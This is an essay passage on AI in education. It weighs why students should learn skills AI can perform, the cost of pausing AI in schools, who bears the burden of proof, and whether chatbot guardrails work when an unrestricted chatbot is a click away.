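Pay is the weakest of the three reasons, because nobody knows which skills employers will want in ten years. It is an equally weak reason to teach AI use. Lin notes that prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, went from the "hottest job in 2023" to "obsolete" within two years. A school that trains 12-year-olds on today's AI tools is guessing about future jobs just as much as one that teaches them to write code by hand.

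Friedler and Turner Lee argue that employers won't need students for jobs that AI can do, so students should learn to produce new ideas and tell truth from fiction. This advice works only as long as AI is worse than graduates at both. *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2026) rejects the story that AI will make human intellectual and creative work obsolete. But that could still happen, and illustration students deserve a franker answer about their prospects.

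General skills are still the safer choice. People who read, reason and explain well can retrain when their jobs change, and Weingarten argues that AI makes these abilities more important. But this argument supports literacy and numeracy much more than any particular craft.

#### Skills for checking AI

People can't check what they don't understand. Lin adds that looking everything up cancels the time AI saves, so a checker must already know the subject. He also wrote in 2025 that chatbots can't count or do basic maths, but that part of his argument is now outdated.

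As AI makes fewer mistakes, people find fewer errors per hour of checking, and software can do some of the checking, such as running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof. Fewer people may then need to know how to check AI's work, but those who do will need to be highly skilled because the remaining errors will be hard to spot. This could justify deep training for some doctors, engineers and editors, but it is a weak reason to teach every teenager to write code.

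Checking also includes deciding whether the result is what anyone wanted. Software can test whether a program meets its specification, but not whether the specification was a good idea. In art, this judgment is most of the job, because there is no single correct way to draw something like a storm at sea. An illustrator has to know what she wants the storm to feel like, and people work that out partly by trying to draw it.

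#### Skills for their own sake

Lin asks his students to imagine living in an English-speaking country without knowing English and depending on a translation app. He argues that a perfect app would get them through the day, but their lives would still be worse. He also mentions the satisfaction of drawing a picture yourself instead of typing a description of it. Burkett (2025) argues in *Why My Students Shouldn't Use AI* that students who hand questions about climate change or assisted suicide to an algorithm miss the point of philosophy, which is to form their own answers.

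One reason to learn a skill is that people enjoy it or grow through it, and better AI does little to weaken that reason. Computers beat the best human chess players decades ago, and children still join chess clubs. A teenager who loves drawing can go on loving it when a machine draws better. But it is harder to justify making people practise on these grounds, since those who don't enjoy drawing or grow through it could reasonably spend the time on something else, such as the guitar.

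Schools should probably require the basics and some exposure to many other subjects, then give students more choice as they grow up. Children can't choose novels or philosophy later if they never learned to read well, and they can't know whether they like drawing until they get past the first bad drawings. Lin similarly defends compulsory general courses at university because they introduce students to subjects they would never have picked.

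Whether a limit on AI makes sense depends on why a student needs the skill. Limits are easiest to justify for reading, writing, arithmetic and reasoning, which people need for several reasons. For a craft that a student has chosen, such as animation, the limits should follow from what she wants to be able to do. For a skill that she neither needs nor values, a limit protects very little, and the teacher should consider dropping the exercise.

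### Where the two sides part

Most people in this debate agree that a pupil who copies every answer learns less, and that a blind student should keep her screen reader. They disagree about how much harm waiting would do, which side has the burden of proof, and whether guardrails work.

#### The cost of waiting

Leonie Haimson, a privacy campaigner quoted by Fortune, says it took more than ten years to ban phones from schools and that children can't wait that long again. New York state senator Jabari Brisport, a former maths teacher, told the mayor's press conference about Photomath, an app that was solving photographed problems and showing the steps several years before ChatGPT. Teachers had to deal with it on their own. For both, waiting for researchers to settle the question means leaving AI in schools in the meantime.

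Casap argues that waiting would keep a useful tool from students. He cites a study which found that children who aren't reading at grade level by the end of third grade are four times as likely to drop out of high school. A five-year pause that starts when a child is six would last until she is 11, so if a reading tool would have helped her, she would get it too late.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a school thinks an AI tool has a probability $p$ of raising its pupils' skills by an amount $g$, and otherwise lowers them by $h$. If a loss counts $k$ times as heavily as a gain, because it is harder to undo, the school should allow the tool when

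$$p\,g > (1-p)\,k\,h$$

If the possible gain and loss are the same size and count equally, the school needs to be more than 50% sure that the tool helps to allow it. If a loss counts double, the school needs to be more than two thirds sure. If a missed gain counts double instead, as Casap might say of early reading, it needs to be only more than one third sure. Two people can therefore read the same trials, agree on how likely the tool is to help, and still want opposite rules.

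#### The burden of proof

Supporters of a pause want companies to prove that their products help. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits pupils in elementary or middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. R Street would instead put the burden of proof on those who want a pause, by allowing experiments and dealing with specific harms as they emerge.

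Any rule about who must provide evidence first favours one side. An ordinary chatbot can do a pupil's homework, which a textbook can't, and the Turkish trial shows that it can do measurable harm within a few lessons. That seems reason enough to require a randomised trial from the seller of a general-purpose chatbot before schools buy it, though this may seem unfair because schools rarely require one for a textbook. The case is weaker for a tool that only listens to children read.

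Whoever bears the burden of proof needs a way to meet it. A classroom trial is the best way to find out whether a product helps, but Fairplay's model policy would make districts end their AI pilots within three months. If every district adopted the policy, the evidence that could justify ending the pause would have to come from elsewhere. New York kept pilots in high schools but has none for younger pupils. Mamdani's standard is hard to meet while companies pay for many of the trials.

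Weingarten proposes an independent research group that takes no industry money, which would solve this problem. She says the federal government is withholding $289 million that Congress approved for education research. Her union runs its AI training academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so even critics of the industry find it hard to do without its money.

The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. The Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a model policy from the campaigners' side, would require each product to meet standards for safety, privacy and effectiveness before students use it. Casap also wants sceptics to distinguish products that have evidence behind them from those that don't. Both would test products one at a time, so they disagree mainly about what pupils should do until the products have been tested.

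#### Guardrails when an ordinary chatbot is a tab away

Schools could avoid much of the argument if they could provide every pupil with a chatbot that helps without giving answers. Fairplay says students can easily get round such guardrails. Brake points out that ChatGPT's study mode, which is meant to encourage learning, is little more than a set of instructions that OpenAI adds at the start of the conversation. A student who gets tired of its questions can switch back to the ordinary version with a click.

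Brookings describes a national programme in Estonia that trained teachers and gave students in grades 11 and 12 a version of ChatGPT designed to support reasoning. After a year, 73.4% of teachers agreed that students could produce high-quality work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. The students were lukewarm about the tool, and many said they took questions to AI before asking a teacher.

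The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that the programme made anything worse. It also can't show which chatbot the students used for the work they couldn't explain. They may have used the school's version in class and an ordinary one at home, in which case the guardrails worked as designed but made no difference.

Guardrails are therefore more likely to work in class, where a teacher can see the screen, than at home. The Turkish and Sierra Leonean pupils who used restricted chatbots did so in class. For homework, a school has more control over grades than over software. If grades depend on work done in class, a pupil who switches to an unrestricted chatbot at home still loses the practice, but he no longer gets a better grade for it. He may still copy to save time, but this no longer puts honest students at a disadvantage.
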